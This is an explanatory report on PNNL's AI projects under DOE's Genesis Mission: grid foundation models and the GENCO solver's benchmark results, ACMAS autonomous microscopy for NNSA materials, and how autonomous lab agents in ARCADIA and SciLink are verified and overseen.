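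AI agents would make these tools easier to use. A planner might ask in ordinary language whether a substation could supply a new factory. The agent would help choose the assumptions, prepare the data, run the simulation, check the results and write a summary. NLR has already worked on eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators.

NLR's page, updated in October 2026, still describes what foundation models could do for the grid and includes no results from the operator tests that PNNL announced in February.

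### PNNL's part in GridAI

PNNL contributes its experience of modelling utilities and grids. It combines physics-based simulations with AI training and develops ways to train and test the foundation model and the agents at large scale. Simulations can supply cases missing from the records, such as the loss of two major lines on the hottest day of the year. The team can train the model on some of these cases and test it on others.

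The laboratory has also taken on three jobs that will affect whether operators can trust the result:

- **AI assurance** means collecting evidence that a system works and finding out where it stops working. Tests might show, for instance, that the model is reliable only up to a certain level of demand.
- **Cybersecurity** covers attacks on the model and its data. An intruder who changed a few sensor readings might be able to hide an overload. Hamann and colleagues add that attackers could use a grid model's skill at filling in missing data to infer sensitive details about a power system.
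- **Interpretability** means helping people understand how the model reached an answer. An operator who receives advice to cut power to a factory needs to know which line is in danger.

This work fits PNNL's role in ModCon, where its staff also run the safety and security group. PNNL's project summary lists the three jobs but does not describe the methods or give results.

### Brookhaven's GridFM project

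The target of a billion cases a day belongs to a different Genesis project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. DOE awarded the project $14.2 million over three years, including $3.9 million for Brookhaven, according to the lab's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. The principal investigator is Hendrik Hamann, who led the 2024 paper on grid foundation models.

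Brookhaven's project will develop a foundation model called GridFM to simulate the effects of connecting new loads, such as data centres. GridAI has a wider purpose that includes day-to-day grid operation and agents to help operators. Brookhaven's target of a billion fast answers is easier to check than anything GridAI has announced, but the answers will be useful only if they are accurate enough.

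PNNL does not appear to take part in GridFM. Brookhaven's long list of partners includes NLR, IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft, several New York utilities and the state's grid operator, but not PNNL, and PNNL does not list GridFM among its own Phase II projects. NLR is part of both projects, so the two teams could still share what they learn through it.

GridFM is also the name of a wider community of more than 200 organisations, which IBM Research founded and Hamann leads. In 2025 the community was still mostly planning. The Department of Energy's *GridFM* (2025) highlights a proposed framework for managing the grid with AI and a workshop at Argonne for more than 100 people. The community released its first solver in 2026.

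### What GENCO can do

IBM Research, the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec and several research partners developed that solver, GENCO. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) tested it on three tasks: the power-flow calculation; optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits; and state estimation, which infers the grid's condition from incomplete and unreliable measurements.

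For power flow, GENCO works as follows:

1. A neural network reads a map of the grid's nodes and lines, with the known generation and demand.
2. It predicts the voltage and angle at each node.
3. Ordinary physics equations turn the prediction into power flows and show how far each node is from balance.
4. The network uses these imbalances to correct its prediction, then goes through the cycle again.

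This is broadly similar to Newton–Raphson, except that the network has learned how to make the corrections. It always makes the same number of corrections, so a hard case takes no longer than an easy one, but it stops even if a large error remains.

The table shows the results for the smallest and fastest version of GENCO. The researchers trained it separately for each grid.

| Nodes in the grid | Speed compared with the full AC method | Speed compared with the DC approximation | Average power imbalance compared with DC |
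|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 1.8 times | 0.6 times | 17 times smaller |
| 500 | 2.1 times | 0.4 times | 2.5 times smaller |
| 2,000 | 28.2 times | 0.5 times | 1.2 times smaller |
| 10,000 | 29.1 times | 0.6 times | 1.6 times larger |

GENCO is most useful on large grids, where it is much faster than the full method. But it is only about half as fast as the DC approximation that engineers already use, and no more accurate at balancing power on the largest grid. Its main advantage over the DC approximation is that it also predicts reactive power and voltages, which an operator worried about low voltage would need.

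Some of the sudden jump between 500 and 2,000 nodes may come from a change of software. Puech and colleagues chose the fastest version of the AC software that could solve each grid, so they used one version for grids of up to 500 nodes and another for larger ones. A comparison with the commercial programs that utilities use might also give a different figure.

The speedup is also far below the 1,000 to 10,000 times that Hamann and colleagues projected in 2024. The method of comparison probably explains much of the difference. Earlier studies often compared a powerful graphics processor with a single core of an ordinary processor, while Puech and colleagues used an 84-core processor. If the work divided perfectly among those cores, a program 29 times faster than all 84 together would be about 2,400 times faster than one.

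At a summit in July 2026, Hamann made the larger claim that AI had cut simulation studies for connecting data centres from months to minutes. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit* reports this claim and also gives a speedup of up to 1,000 times for some analyses. The article does not explain how these speedups were measured, so GENCO's factor of about 30 is better evidence for power flow.

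GENCO did better on optimal power flow, where it was up to 81 times faster than the full method and four to seven times faster than the DC version. In a separate test, the cost of its solutions differed from that of the best known ones by at most 0.3% on average. For state estimation, it was more accurate than the standard method on small grids but less accurate on larger ones. It always gave an answer, even when the standard method failed.

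These speeds don't include the computing time needed for training. Producing about 199,000 solved examples for a grid of 2,000 nodes took 248 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core). A utility would save computing time overall only if it ran a large number of cases.

### Unfamiliar grids and real data

GENCO was the most accurate of four neural solvers on a public test with 118 nodes. When all the lines were working, its average imbalance was 0.28% of the average power at a node. The next best, CANOS-PF, had 4.2%, and the other two had errors of roughly 40% to 50%.

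All four did badly on grids they had not seen in training. GENCO's average imbalance was 0.27 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that combines ordinary and reactive power) on the familiar grid, 49 MVA on an unfamiliar one with 57 nodes, and 870 MVA on a third with 500 nodes. The last two imbalances are too large for the results to be used to run a power system.

The researchers trained another version of GENCO on 100 grids cut out of larger ones, then tested it on the 118-node grid. Its average imbalance was 11.07 MW at first, much worse than the DC method's 2.30 MW, but fell to 1.93 MW after training on 1,000 examples from the new grid and to 0.27 MW after 10,000. General training therefore reduced the amount of local data the model needed, although each utility would still have to supply some.

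The best test on a real grid used half-hourly records from Hydro-Québec's transmission network in 2024. The researchers trained GENCO first on simulated data for this network, then on 15,000 of the real records. Its average imbalance on other records was 3.36 MW, slightly worse than the DC method's 2.90 MW. The simulated data helped a great deal, since a version trained only on the real records had an imbalance of 21.1 MW.

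On simulated data for the same network, GENCO's error had been 1.1 MW, compared with 2.89 MW for the DC method. The simulations therefore overstated GENCO's advantage, and other projects that rely on simulations may have the same problem. The real records also came from a single year, so the test does not show how well GENCO would work after the utility built new lines or power stations.

This test used stored records. François Mirallès of Hydro-Québec called the work "a necessary first step", and Brookhaven does not present GENCO as a replacement for established control-room tools.

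### Rare events

AI would help operators most on days unlike those in their records, when a model is also most likely to be wrong. GridAI addresses this by including past emergencies and stress tests in the training data.

GENCO's results suggest that this can work for some kinds of trouble. Only 1,979 of about 28 million line records in one dataset showed an overload. Even so, GENCO's predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points for lines carrying 100% to 110% of their limit. The researchers had trained this version on cases with up to two failed components, but it balanced power better than the DC method even when 20 had failed.

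However, they removed those components at random. A storm tends to knock out lines that are close together, which may be the lines that would have backed each other up. A test based on the paths of real storms would be more convincing.

GENCO performed much worse when the grid was close to collapse. On the 118-node grid, its average imbalance was then about 80 times higher than in normal conditions. Adding more near-collapse cases to the training data improved its performance on them but worsened it in normal conditions. Using separate models for the two conditions could solve this, but someone would have to decide when to switch between them.

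### Answers that break physical laws

Some of GENCO's errors are much larger than its average error. In the worst cases, the imbalance at a node was often several times the average power there. Errors this large might mask an overload or cause a false alarm.

Power flow has an advantage over many other uses of AI because software can check an answer quickly by putting it back into the equations. GENCO's developers propose using this check after GENCO calculates all the cases. A program would flag those with large imbalances or possible overloads, and a conventional solver would redo them.

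The time saved then depends on how many cases the program flags. If GENCO is 29 times faster and 1% of cases need a second calculation, the whole process is about 22 times faster than the conventional method. If 10% need one, it is only about 7 times faster. A stricter check is safer but slower, so a utility would have to decide how strict the check should be for its own grid.

The check cannot detect errors in the input data, and conventional software has the same limitation. If a repair crew has switched off a line that the database still lists as working, the equations may balance even though the solution does not match the actual grid.

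### Confidential utility data

Utilities have good reasons to protect their data, which could reveal weak points to an attacker or commercial information to a competitor. The data are also scattered across about 3,200 US utilities. Fenu (2025), in *Grid Foundation Models for Distribution System State Estimation*, points out that regulators, regional operators and utilities work with different priorities, timetables and data formats.

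The GridAI team's answer is privacy-preserving federated learning, according to NLR's Genesis Mission page. In its usual form, this works as follows:

1. A central team sends the same model to several utilities.
2. Each utility trains its copy on its own computers, using its own data.
3. The utilities send back the changes to the model but keep the data.
4. The central team combines the changes and sends out an improved model.

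The changes can still reveal something about the data behind them. Hamann and colleagues suggest adding random noise, which makes the model a little less accurate, or encrypting the calculations, which slows training. They also propose training a model on public and simulated data first, then letting each utility adapt it behind its own firewall. The Hydro-Québec results support this approach, since GENCO did poorly on the real records until it had trained on some of them.

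### Who answers for a bad recommendation

NLR says that human experts "remain responsible for reviewing assumptions, validating outputs, and approving decisions", so the AI only advises. That statement does not settle how a utility, its staff and the laboratories that built the model would share the blame if an operator followed bad advice and caused a blackout.

An operator's approval also means little if the operator has no time to check the results. An operator with three hours could probably repeat one important calculation with conventional software, but could not review the assumptions behind a million cases. Interpretability could help by showing which few assumptions matter most. Hamann and colleagues acknowledge that operators generally prefer models they can understand, and that good performance alone may not earn their trust.

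For now, AI is easier to justify in planning than in the control room, because a planner can spend a week investigating a strange result and a screening mistake does not cut off anyone's electricity. The evidence so far best supports using AI to decide which cases need a full calculation.

### The July 2026 grid projects

PNNL leads one grid project among the exploratory Phase I awards that DOE announced in July 2026, and it contributes to others. All of these grid projects are mainly about planning.

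Elizondo and Duan lead SwiftFlow-EMT, which is meant to speed up simulations of electromagnetic transients, the very fast changes in voltage and current that follow a disturbance. The power-flow equation cannot show these changes because it describes a grid in a steady state. Transients matter more now because solar farms, batteries and large data centres connect to the grid through power electronics that react within a fraction of a second.

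Simulating them takes a lot of computing because the software has to advance in tiny steps. Hamann and colleagues cite a program that needs 29 seconds to simulate one second on a simplified, 240-node model of the western grid. That second takes 20,000 steps of 50 microseconds each.

PNNL plans to train a small foundation model on detailed simulations and data from test hardware. The model could imitate the whole of a small network, but on a large one it would cover only the area of interest and leave the rest to a simpler simulation. It would also pick out the cases that need a full simulation, much as GENCO's developers propose for power flow. An AI assistant would prepare the data, run the simulations and help to interpret the results. The project will draw on GridAI's work. In this first phase, it aims only to show that the method works in a laboratory.

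Arizona State University leads a project on how to decide which power plants and transmission lines to build. Karen Fisher-Vanden heads the team, and Casey Burleyson of PNNL is one of five co-principal investigators, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*. Planners cannot run their most detailed models for every combination of demand, technology and weather. The team will build a fast AI model that approximates a detailed one and use it to reduce thousands of possible futures to a few representative ones.

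The researchers will choose them using Bayesian networks, which map how one uncertain factor affects the probability of another. For example, a hot summer makes high demand more likely, which may make a new line worth building. People can inspect these links, so the method is easier to explain than most neural networks.

The project will test the method on the northeastern US. The team aims to produce results of the same quality with 60% less computing time, or results that are 50% better in the same time. It also aims to make results 30% more robust when researchers repeat the analysis. PNNL's summary does not define "quality", and the team will need to do so before anyone can judge the second target.

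The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) leads a project on how uncertainty in the weather and the economy affects plans for the grid. Nathalie Voisin leads PNNL's part, which will use generative AI to create realistic patterns of demand at individual nodes and of power transfers between regions. MIT's planning model will then use these patterns to choose investments, accounting for the gas network that supplies many power stations.

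The researchers will try the method in New England and Texas, with advisers from both grid operators. MIT expects AI to make one part of the work, the analysis of weather uncertainty, 1,000 times faster. The speedup for a complete planning study would be smaller because the other steps also take time.

PNNL's Draguna Vrabie is working on electricity demand as part of a Johns Hopkins University-led project on data-centre cooling. US data centres use about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the project's summary gives a forecast of between 200 and 500 by 2030. Separate systems usually control the cooling of the chips, the racks and the building. The team wants AI to coordinate these systems, respond in less than a tenth of a second and cut energy use by 15%.

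## ACMAS and the automated study of nuclear weapons materials

PNNL leads Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS) for NNSA, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons. Characterising a material means measuring its structure, composition and properties. PNNL wants AI to do much of this work at the electron microscope, so that NNSA can find out sooner whether materials made by new methods match those made by the old ones.

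### Why NNSA has to compare old and new materials

NNSA can't always make a part the original way. According to the Department of Energy's April 2026 budget request, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, NNSA has dropped some old processes because they were unsafe and has not used others for more than 30 years. It wants replacements that are less hazardous and more efficient.

A new process can produce metal that has the right chemical composition but behaves differently from metal made by the old process. For example, a metal that cools faster usually forms smaller crystals, which tend to make it stronger. Aaron Luttman, the senior advisor to ACMAS, said NNSA therefore has to make sure that new methods produce "materials that behave the same way as the old processes".

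These checks are slow even when the process is old. *Depleted Uranium Management*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes a case from 2020, when NNSA was restarting production of a uranium alloy after a gap of more than ten years. Once the process was running, the factory would still need "a couple years of evaluation and testing" to show that the alloy met the requirements.

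Many other new methods may need similar checks. In *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, GAO counted almost 600 manufacturing research projects at NNSA's sites in fiscal 2021, costing about $300 million. In a later review of two weapons programmes, GAO found that most of the technologies it had data on were less mature at the start of development than NNSA's rules required.

NNSA is also trying to increase production. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026), who runs NNSA, told a House subcommittee that the agency would now focus on making weapons as well as on the science of maintaining them. Two months later, NNSA announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its staff designed with AI, 3D-printed, and dropped from 32,000 feet in two flight tests. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and said it was seven times faster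 and 15 times cheaper to develop than with traditional manufacturing, but did not give the times or costs behind those figures. NNSA credited other laboratories for the work, but not PNNL. If NNSA can make other parts that quickly, slow materials testing will account for more of the total delay.

### Why PNNL leads

PNNL has studied uranium and plutonium for decades and has microscopes in rooms where staff can handle both. It is not one of NNSA's three weapons laboratories, which are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore (LLNL) and Sandia. PNNL's *Microscopy for Nuclear Energy Materials* describes a suite of four laboratory spaces designed for examining radioactive samples, with a separate fume hood for preparing them. PNNL also gained experience in automating microscopes through AutoEM.

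Luttman is a mathematician who began his career in computer vision, the use of software to interpret images. According to his PNNL profile, he worked for nearly a decade at the Nevada National Security Site, partly as an adviser to NNSA, before joining the laboratory in 2019.

PNNL already does related work for NNSA by hand. Since 2024 it has made small plutonium samples for JASPER, an LLNL-led programme that studies how the metal behaves at extreme pressures and temperatures. JASPER is separate from ACMAS but gives some idea of how long nuclear materials take to handle. PNNL's *JASPER Collaboration Hits Nuclear Bullseye* (2026) reports that the first sample took about six weeks to make. The team then gained experience and added equipment and staff, and by late 2025 it could make twice as many in a similar time.

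### What a scanning electron microscope shows

AutoEM's microscope sends electrons through a very thin sample. ACMAS will use scanning electron microscopes, which move an electron beam across the surface of a thicker sample. The beam produces several signals that each give different information about the metal.

| Signal | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Low-energy electrons knocked out of the surface | Shape and texture, including cracks and pores |
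| Electrons that bounce back from the beam | Differences in composition, since heavier elements look brighter |
| X-rays | Which elements are present, and roughly how much of each |
| Patterns made by electrons scattering from the crystal | The direction in which each crystal points |

Most metals consist of many small crystals, called grains. Their size, shape and orientation, along with any impurities between them, make up the microstructure, which affects how the metal bends, cracks and corrodes. A micrograph can show that one batch has larger grains than another, or that an impurity has collected at the grain edges.

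The microscope shows little below the surface, so researchers have to cut the metal open to examine its interior. The microscope also does not measure strength, so they need other tests to find out how the metal behaves.

### The ACMAS loop

PNNL describes ACMAS as a system of AI agents that will turn scanning electron microscopes into "autonomous materials science platforms". The system will image a large sample, analyse the data, use the results to decide what to measure next, and repeat the process with little or no human intervention. PNNL has not explained how the software will make these decisions. A typical system of this kind might work as follows:

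1. The microscope makes a quick, coarse map of the whole surface.
2. Software divides the map into types of region and marks any that look unusual or that it cannot classify.
3. The microscope moves to some of these places and takes detailed images or X-ray measurements.
4. The software updates its description of the sample and chooses the next places, until more data would hardly change the result.

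Choosing which places to image in detail can save days of microscope time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a sample is one centimetre square and the microscope takes a millionth of a second per pixel. Imaging the whole surface with pixels 10 nanometres wide would require a trillion pixels and take more than 11 days. A coarse map with pixels one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide would take less than two minutes. The microscope could then image 100 squares, each 50 micrometres wide, at the finer setting in about 42 minutes. These times exclude moving and focusing.

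The 100 detailed squares would cover only 0.25% of the surface, so the software could easily miss anything the coarse map does not show. The software could also produce a misleading average. If impurities cover 1% of the metal but the software takes half of its detailed images there, a simple count would make them look 50 times as common as they are. One solution is to take some images at random locations to estimate averages and use the rest to investigate unusual features.

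### The target of 10 samples every three months

By the end of the project, PNNL aims to analyse 10 samples of its uranium alloy every three months. At that rate, it would analyse 120 in three years, compared with fewer than 10 in the three years before.

This is a large increase, but smaller than the "orders-of-magnitude faster speeds" Luttman said NNSA needs. Two orders of magnitude would be a factor of 100, which would take PNNL from nine samples in three years to 75 every three months, rather than 10. Luttman may have meant only the speed of the microscope work, or a longer-term goal.

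Faster microscopes may not be enough to reach even the lower target. If PNNL works on one sample at a time and microscopy takes up a share *p* of the total, then making microscopy instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If microscopy and the analysis of its data take half the time now, speeding them up could at most double PNNL's output. For a twelvefold increase, they would have to take at least 92% of the time. PNNL has not published a breakdown of the time. It could also increase its output by preparing several samples at once or using more microscopes, but then only part of the gain would come from AI.

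The starting figure is also hard to interpret. Luttman said PNNL "had the opportunity to process" fewer than 10 samples, so the limit may have been the supply of metal, the budget or access to the laboratory. To show what AI contributed, PNNL could report how many hours each step took before and after the change, and how much of each sample it examined.

### What faster imaging leaves undone

Staff have to cut, mount and polish a sample before examining it under a microscope. Polishing can leave scratches or distort the metal, and uranium tarnishes in air, so two pieces of the same metal can look different if staff prepare them differently. Staff also have to control contamination, keep track of the material and dispose of the waste safely. A robot might eventually do some of this, but PNNL has described ACMAS only as a system for microscopes.

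Calibration takes time too. If the magnification is off by 5%, every grain will appear 5% too large or too small, and an autonomous system could repeat the error across thousands of images. Regularly measuring a reference sample of known dimensions would reveal the error.

*Mind the Gap* (2025), by Grace Guinan, two PNNL researchers and others, describes several problems with autonomous microscopes. The team told AutoEM to take evenly spaced pictures across a sample, but the spacing varied considerably and the stage drifted sideways. Existing autofocus programs work only in a narrow range of conditions, and each manufacturer has its own software, so researchers often have to write new programs for routine tasks.

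Those tests used a transmission microscope, often at the scale of single atoms. Stage errors should matter less when ACMAS maps features thousands of times larger, and image-matching software like AutoEM's can correct some of them.

Checking the AI's interpretation is probably harder. Guinan and colleagues found that ready-made AI models failed on their material because the developers had trained them on other materials. The team also had difficulty testing its own model because nobody knew the correct answer for every image. Researchers usually compare a model's output with an expert's labels, but experts make mistakes and disagree. The field also lacks standard test images for common cases, including metals made of many grains. PNNL may have more images of uranium than most laboratories, but it has fewer than 10 recent samples of this alloy, so it could have few independent examples for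 training and testing.

Relying on one type of signal can also mislead researchers. In a study of radiation damage that Guinan and colleagues describe, neither images nor X-ray measurements alone were enough to identify the damaged region accurately. The images were sensitive to flaws from sample preparation, while the X-ray measurements were better at showing changes in composition. A model that used both did better, although its results depended on how the researchers combined the data.

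### Other autonomous microscopes in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers are trying to remove the delay at the microscope. *From Photons to Electrons* (Slautin, Barakati and colleagues, 2026) argues that slow characterisation still limits the practical use of AI's predictions about materials. Its solution combines automated electron microscopy with "random libraries" of materials. Sergei Kalinin, a co-author, has a joint post at PNNL.

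Georgia Tech's *Accelerating Discovery With AI* describes a more ambitious idea, "thinking" electron microscopes with built-in AI agents, which would work as scientists' partners. In July 2026 DOE also chose a University of Florida-led team to build an autonomous platform that combines electron microscopy, AI and modelling. The project aims to develop stronger, more heat-resistant materials for aerospace, energy and nuclear uses, according to the University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team will speed up* (2026). These projects show that ACMAS is part of a wider trend, but they are not evidence that an agent can reliably judge uranium samples.

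Sandia has taken a more cautious approach to a related task, inspecting finished parts. Its software ranks possible defects so that inspectors see the most suspicious ones first. Previously, an inspector could spend 45 minutes examining a part before finding a defect on the last side. Inspectors can overrule the software, and a person always makes the final decision, according to R&D World. ACMAS could combine the two approaches by having AI collect the data and people decide whether the material is acceptable. PNNL already plans human checkpoints for autonomous experiments elsewhere in the laboratory.

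### Showing that two materials are equivalent

To show that two materials are effectively the same, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would be harmless, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Failing to find a difference is not enough, especially with few samples.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers consider a difference of up to 2 micrometres in average grain size harmless, and that the average typically varies by 3 micrometres from sample to sample. With five samples of the old metal and five of the new, the usual statistical test would leave an uncertainty of about 3.5 micrometres either way, so the engineers could not rule out a harmful difference even if the two averages were identical. With 40 samples of each, the uncertainty would fall to about 1.1 micrometres, which is small enough to rule one out.

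Those 80 samples would take two years at PNNL's target rate, compared with more than 24 at the old rate. The time saved across many samples is a stronger argument for ACMAS than the speed of any single analysis, because taking thousands more images of the first ten samples would reveal little about how much the metal varies between batches.

Similar grains are only indirect evidence that materials will behave similarly. In slides presented by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022), NNSA acknowledged an "unmet capability need" to predict how changes in microstructure affect a material's performance in weapons. Faster microscopes could supply data for better predictions, but NNSA would also need mechanical tests and studies of how the material ages.

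For some materials, good records of the original may be hard to find. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) notes that much of the country's historical information on nuclear science exists only in written notes, printed documents and photographs. DOE wants AI to turn these into searchable data. But if nobody recorded how a laboratory prepared an old sample, PNNL may need to find and examine a surviving piece of the metal.

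Specialists also have to decide which differences matter. A new metal might have slightly larger grains but fewer impurities, and microscopy alone cannot show whether that is acceptable. PNNL says ACMAS will give its researchers more time to study how materials perform, which suggests that people will still make such judgements. PNNL has not said who would approve a material based on ACMAS data.

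### AI and decisions to use weapons

ACMAS analyzes materials used in nuclear weapons, and a mistake in its analysis could lead NNSA to accept an unsuitable material or reject a good one. This danger is more realistic than the system affecting the use of weapons. PNNL describes no role for it in choosing targets, detecting an attack or deciding whether to use a weapon, and a microscope that measures grains would be of no use for those tasks.

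Other Genesis work for NNSA is broader than ACMAS. A week after Trump's order, NNSA (2025) asked for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". In slides from February 2026, LLNL (2026) proposed a national security AI platform linking supercomputers, experiments and production. The platform's goals included a reliable stockpile and faster development of "defense-ready materials", which is close to the purpose of ACMAS. PNNL has not said whether ACMAS will use the platform.

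### What PNNL has made public

The only partners PNNL names are NNSA and, as a group, NNSA's design laboratories and production plants, which are to use the results. PNNL does not say which of them will supply samples or help check the AI. It also has not identified the uranium alloy.

PNNL does not appear to have published the project's budget, end date or results. Without an end date, outsiders cannot tell when PNNL should reach 10 samples every three months. In December 2026, PNNL's Genesis Mission page listed the laboratory's work on biotechnology, the grid, materials discovery, quantum science and environmental cleanup, but did not name ACMAS. The project may come under materials discovery, or PNNL may have decided to say less about it.

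ACMAS appears to be the only national security project for Genesis that PNNL has described publicly. Luttman's profile says he applies the laboratory's AI to defence programmes and nuclear nonproliferation (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons), but it does not name a Genesis project in either area.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, since detailed data on these materials could help another country's weapons programme, but it makes PNNL's claims harder to check. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors LLNL, argues in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that the laboratory's role in Genesis "deserves close public attention" because it combines classified data, experiments and powerful computers. PNNL could allow some scrutiny of ACMAS without revealing sensitive details by testing it on an ordinary metal, such as steel, and publishing its error rate and the time it saved.

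## How PNNL proposes to check autonomous experiments

In March 2026, PNNL announced that it wants every experiment at the laboratory to involve some autonomy by about 2031. The Center for Robotics and Autonomy, which PNNL introduced that August, is responsible for reaching this goal and for making sure the results are right. Checking the results matters because a system running overnight can base many experiments on one mistake before anyone sees it.

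### The five-year goal

According to PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), Draguna Vrabie pioneered the strategy behind the goal. Physicist Bob Runkle now directs the Center. PNNL is spending more than $5 million a year of its own research money on the shared equipment, software and expertise (PNNL, 2026).

The goal is loosely defined. Runkle said in August that autonomy in a given experiment "may be a very small touch or a firm grasp", so an experiment in which software only suggests the next sample could count as much as one that AI runs from start to finish. The number of experiments at each level of autonomy would be a better measure of progress.

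Scott Godwin, who directs PNNL's Center for Continuum Computing, told GovCIO Media & Research that the laboratory has more than 500 separate environments with computing beside the instruments, each with its own people, procedures and security classifications. A check that works in one of these environments may need changes before it works in another. PNNL is forming a team of specialists, which Godwin called the "pit crew", to help with autonomous experiments.

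### ARCADIA

ARCADIA (Agentic Robotics and Curated AI Data for Intelligent Autonomy) is the software platform meant to connect them. Under PNNL's plan, a researcher describes an experiment in ordinary language and four kinds of AI agent do the rest. Assistant agents propose hypotheses and design the experiment. Execution agents turn the design into instructions for robots and instruments. Control agents monitor incoming data and adjust conditions during the run. Analysis agents interpret the results and suggest what to do next.

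The data go into a "lakehouse", which stores files from many instruments in a form that software can search. ARCADIA is meant to record the origin of each result, keep earlier versions and preserve the full history of every experiment. If two teams got different growth rates for the same microbe, they could look up which instrument and software version each team used.

PNNL writes about much of this in the future tense and describes ARCADIA as still developing from an "emerging capability". But it says it has already deployed a lakehouse with Amazon Web Services.

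ARCADIA's experiments are supposed to have "the appropriate level of human oversight", but PNNL has not said how staff should choose that level. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2026) sensibly proposes that an agent's freedom should depend on how costly, risky and reversible its actions are, and should grow only with evidence of its reliability. Vrabie co-authored the paper, but it is a plan for the whole field, not PNNL policy.

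### SciLink

ARCADIA uses SciLink, a set of AI agents that PNNL developed to plan experiments, analyse data and run simulations. SciLink's original purpose, described in *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025), was to notice unexpected features in measurements of materials, check whether they were new and simulate them.

SciLink gives people the clearest choice about when to step in. PNNL lists three settings:

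- **Co-pilot.** A researcher reviews and approves the agents' actions.
- **Autopilot.** The agents carry out routine steps and refer important decisions to a person. The released software calls this setting "Supervised".
- **Autonomous.** The agents decide for themselves whether to accept a result.

SciLink's public page, *LLM-powered agents for scientific research automation*, lists co-pilot as the default mode for someone who uses the software directly. When another AI program, such as Claude Code, calls SciLink's tools, the default is autonomous. A laboratory that connects such a program to SciLink would have to change the setting if it wanted a person to approve major actions.

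Separate agents in SciLink challenge the results and decide whether the work should continue, go back for revision or wait for a person. They should catch some careless mistakes but, like ModCon's safety agents, they may all miss the same mistake.

For each analysis, SciLink saves the results, charts, a report, the conversation with the user and the experiment description the agents used. For each planning session, it saves the accumulated data, the current plan and any code it wrote for the robots. A scientist can use these files to reconstruct what the agents did. The files include the date of the instrument's last calibration only if the user entered it.

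### Verification and validation

PNNL says it is building the Center on "validation and verification", principles it traces to its early work on checking compliance with nuclear treaties. PNNL doesn't define either term in its announcement, but Ferreira da Silva and colleagues define verification as checking whether people built and ran a workflow correctly, and validation as checking whether the result matches physical reality.

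Suppose a robot has to add 20 milligrams of salt to a vial and measure how well the solution conducts electricity. Verification means checking that the instructions specify 20 milligrams and that the robot followed them, while validation includes comparing the measured conductivity with a reading from a trusted instrument.

Software can do much of the verification by itself. Validation is harder because it needs another measurement, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think this is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computing, where a machine can check the answer. They recommend that, before any high-consequence action, people compare the agent's conclusion with measurements the agent does not control.

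### A faulty sensor in a closed loop

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A robot grows the same microbe in two incubators, one at 30 °C and the other at 37 °C. Each incubator has its own plate reader, which estimates the number of cells from how cloudy the liquid is. The reader for the warmer incubator is accurate for clear samples but reads 20% too high for cloudy ones.

| | 30 °C | 37 °C |
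|---|---|---|
| Real growth in four hours | 8.0 times | 7.5 times |
| Measured growth in four hours | 8.0 times | 9.0 times |
| Real growth rate, per hour | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| Measured growth rate, per hour | 0.520 | 0.549 |

The growth rate is ln(last reading ÷ first reading) ÷ time, so the last figure is ln(9) ÷ 4. If the reader measured every sample 20% too high, the error would cancel out in the ratio. Here only the last reading is wrong, so the microbe seems to grow faster in the warmer incubator.

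In a system like ARCADIA, the error could then spread as follows:

1. The lakehouse stores the reading with the correct time, instrument and software version.
2. An analysis agent calculates the growth rates and ranks 37 °C above 30 °C.
3. A planning agent puts most of the next batch in the warmer incubator, where the same reader measures it. Three copies of each culture agree closely because they all have the same error.
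4. Another agent suggests a biological reason for the result. A search of the literature may rate the finding as new, since nobody else has seen it.
5. A second team trains a model on the shared data, and the model recommends 37 °C for related microbes.

The fault adds ln(1.2) ÷ 4, or about 0.046 per hour, to the rate measured in the warmer incubator. It goes uncorrected because an error this small still produces believable numbers. If the real rate in the warmer incubator were more than 0.046 per hour below the rate at 30 °C, the loop would correct the mistake and the agents would stop preferring that incubator. They would therefore still reject a temperature that killed the microbe.

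Runkle has said that "everything in science must be reproducible", but this result is reproducible for as long as the same reader measures it.

### Which checks would catch it

| Check | Would it catch the faulty reader? | Status at PNNL |
|---|---|---|
| Software reviews the robot's instructions | No, because the instructions are correct | Built and tested for one robot |
| Staff rehearse the experiment on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory | No, unless they simulate a faulty reader | Part of PNNL's Autonomy Studio |
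| AI agents review the result | Possibly, if they have reliable older data to compare | Available in SciLink |
| A scientist approves the result | Possibly, if the scientist knows how fast the microbe normally grows | Available in SciLink; announced as a principle for the Center |
| The system records where each result came from | No, but staff could later find every result from that reader | Lakehouse deployed; ARCADIA still developing |
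| The reader measures samples of known cloudiness | Yes, if some of them are cloudy | Not described for these systems |
| A second instrument measures some of the same cultures | Yes | Not announced as a requirement |

The last two checks are the most reliable and fairly easy to do. Swapping a few plates between the readers would reveal the problem in minutes, and AMP2 already has a flow cytometer that could count the cells another way. PNNL's staff presumably calibrate their instruments as other scientists do, but the laboratory has not said whether its agents will receive the calibration results or stop when an instrument fails.

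PNNL has fitted the Autonomy Studio with motion-capture equipment so staff can compare a robot's real movements with the simulated ones and fix problems before the robot enters a working laboratory. This could prevent the robot from dropping a plate, for example.

PNNL's *Center for Robotics and Autonomy* page also says that autonomous systems can sense when conditions drift from the desired range, respond and document each adjustment. That ability depends on accurate sensors too. If a thermometer read 2 °C too low, a control agent could overheat a healthy culture while accurately documenting each adjustment.

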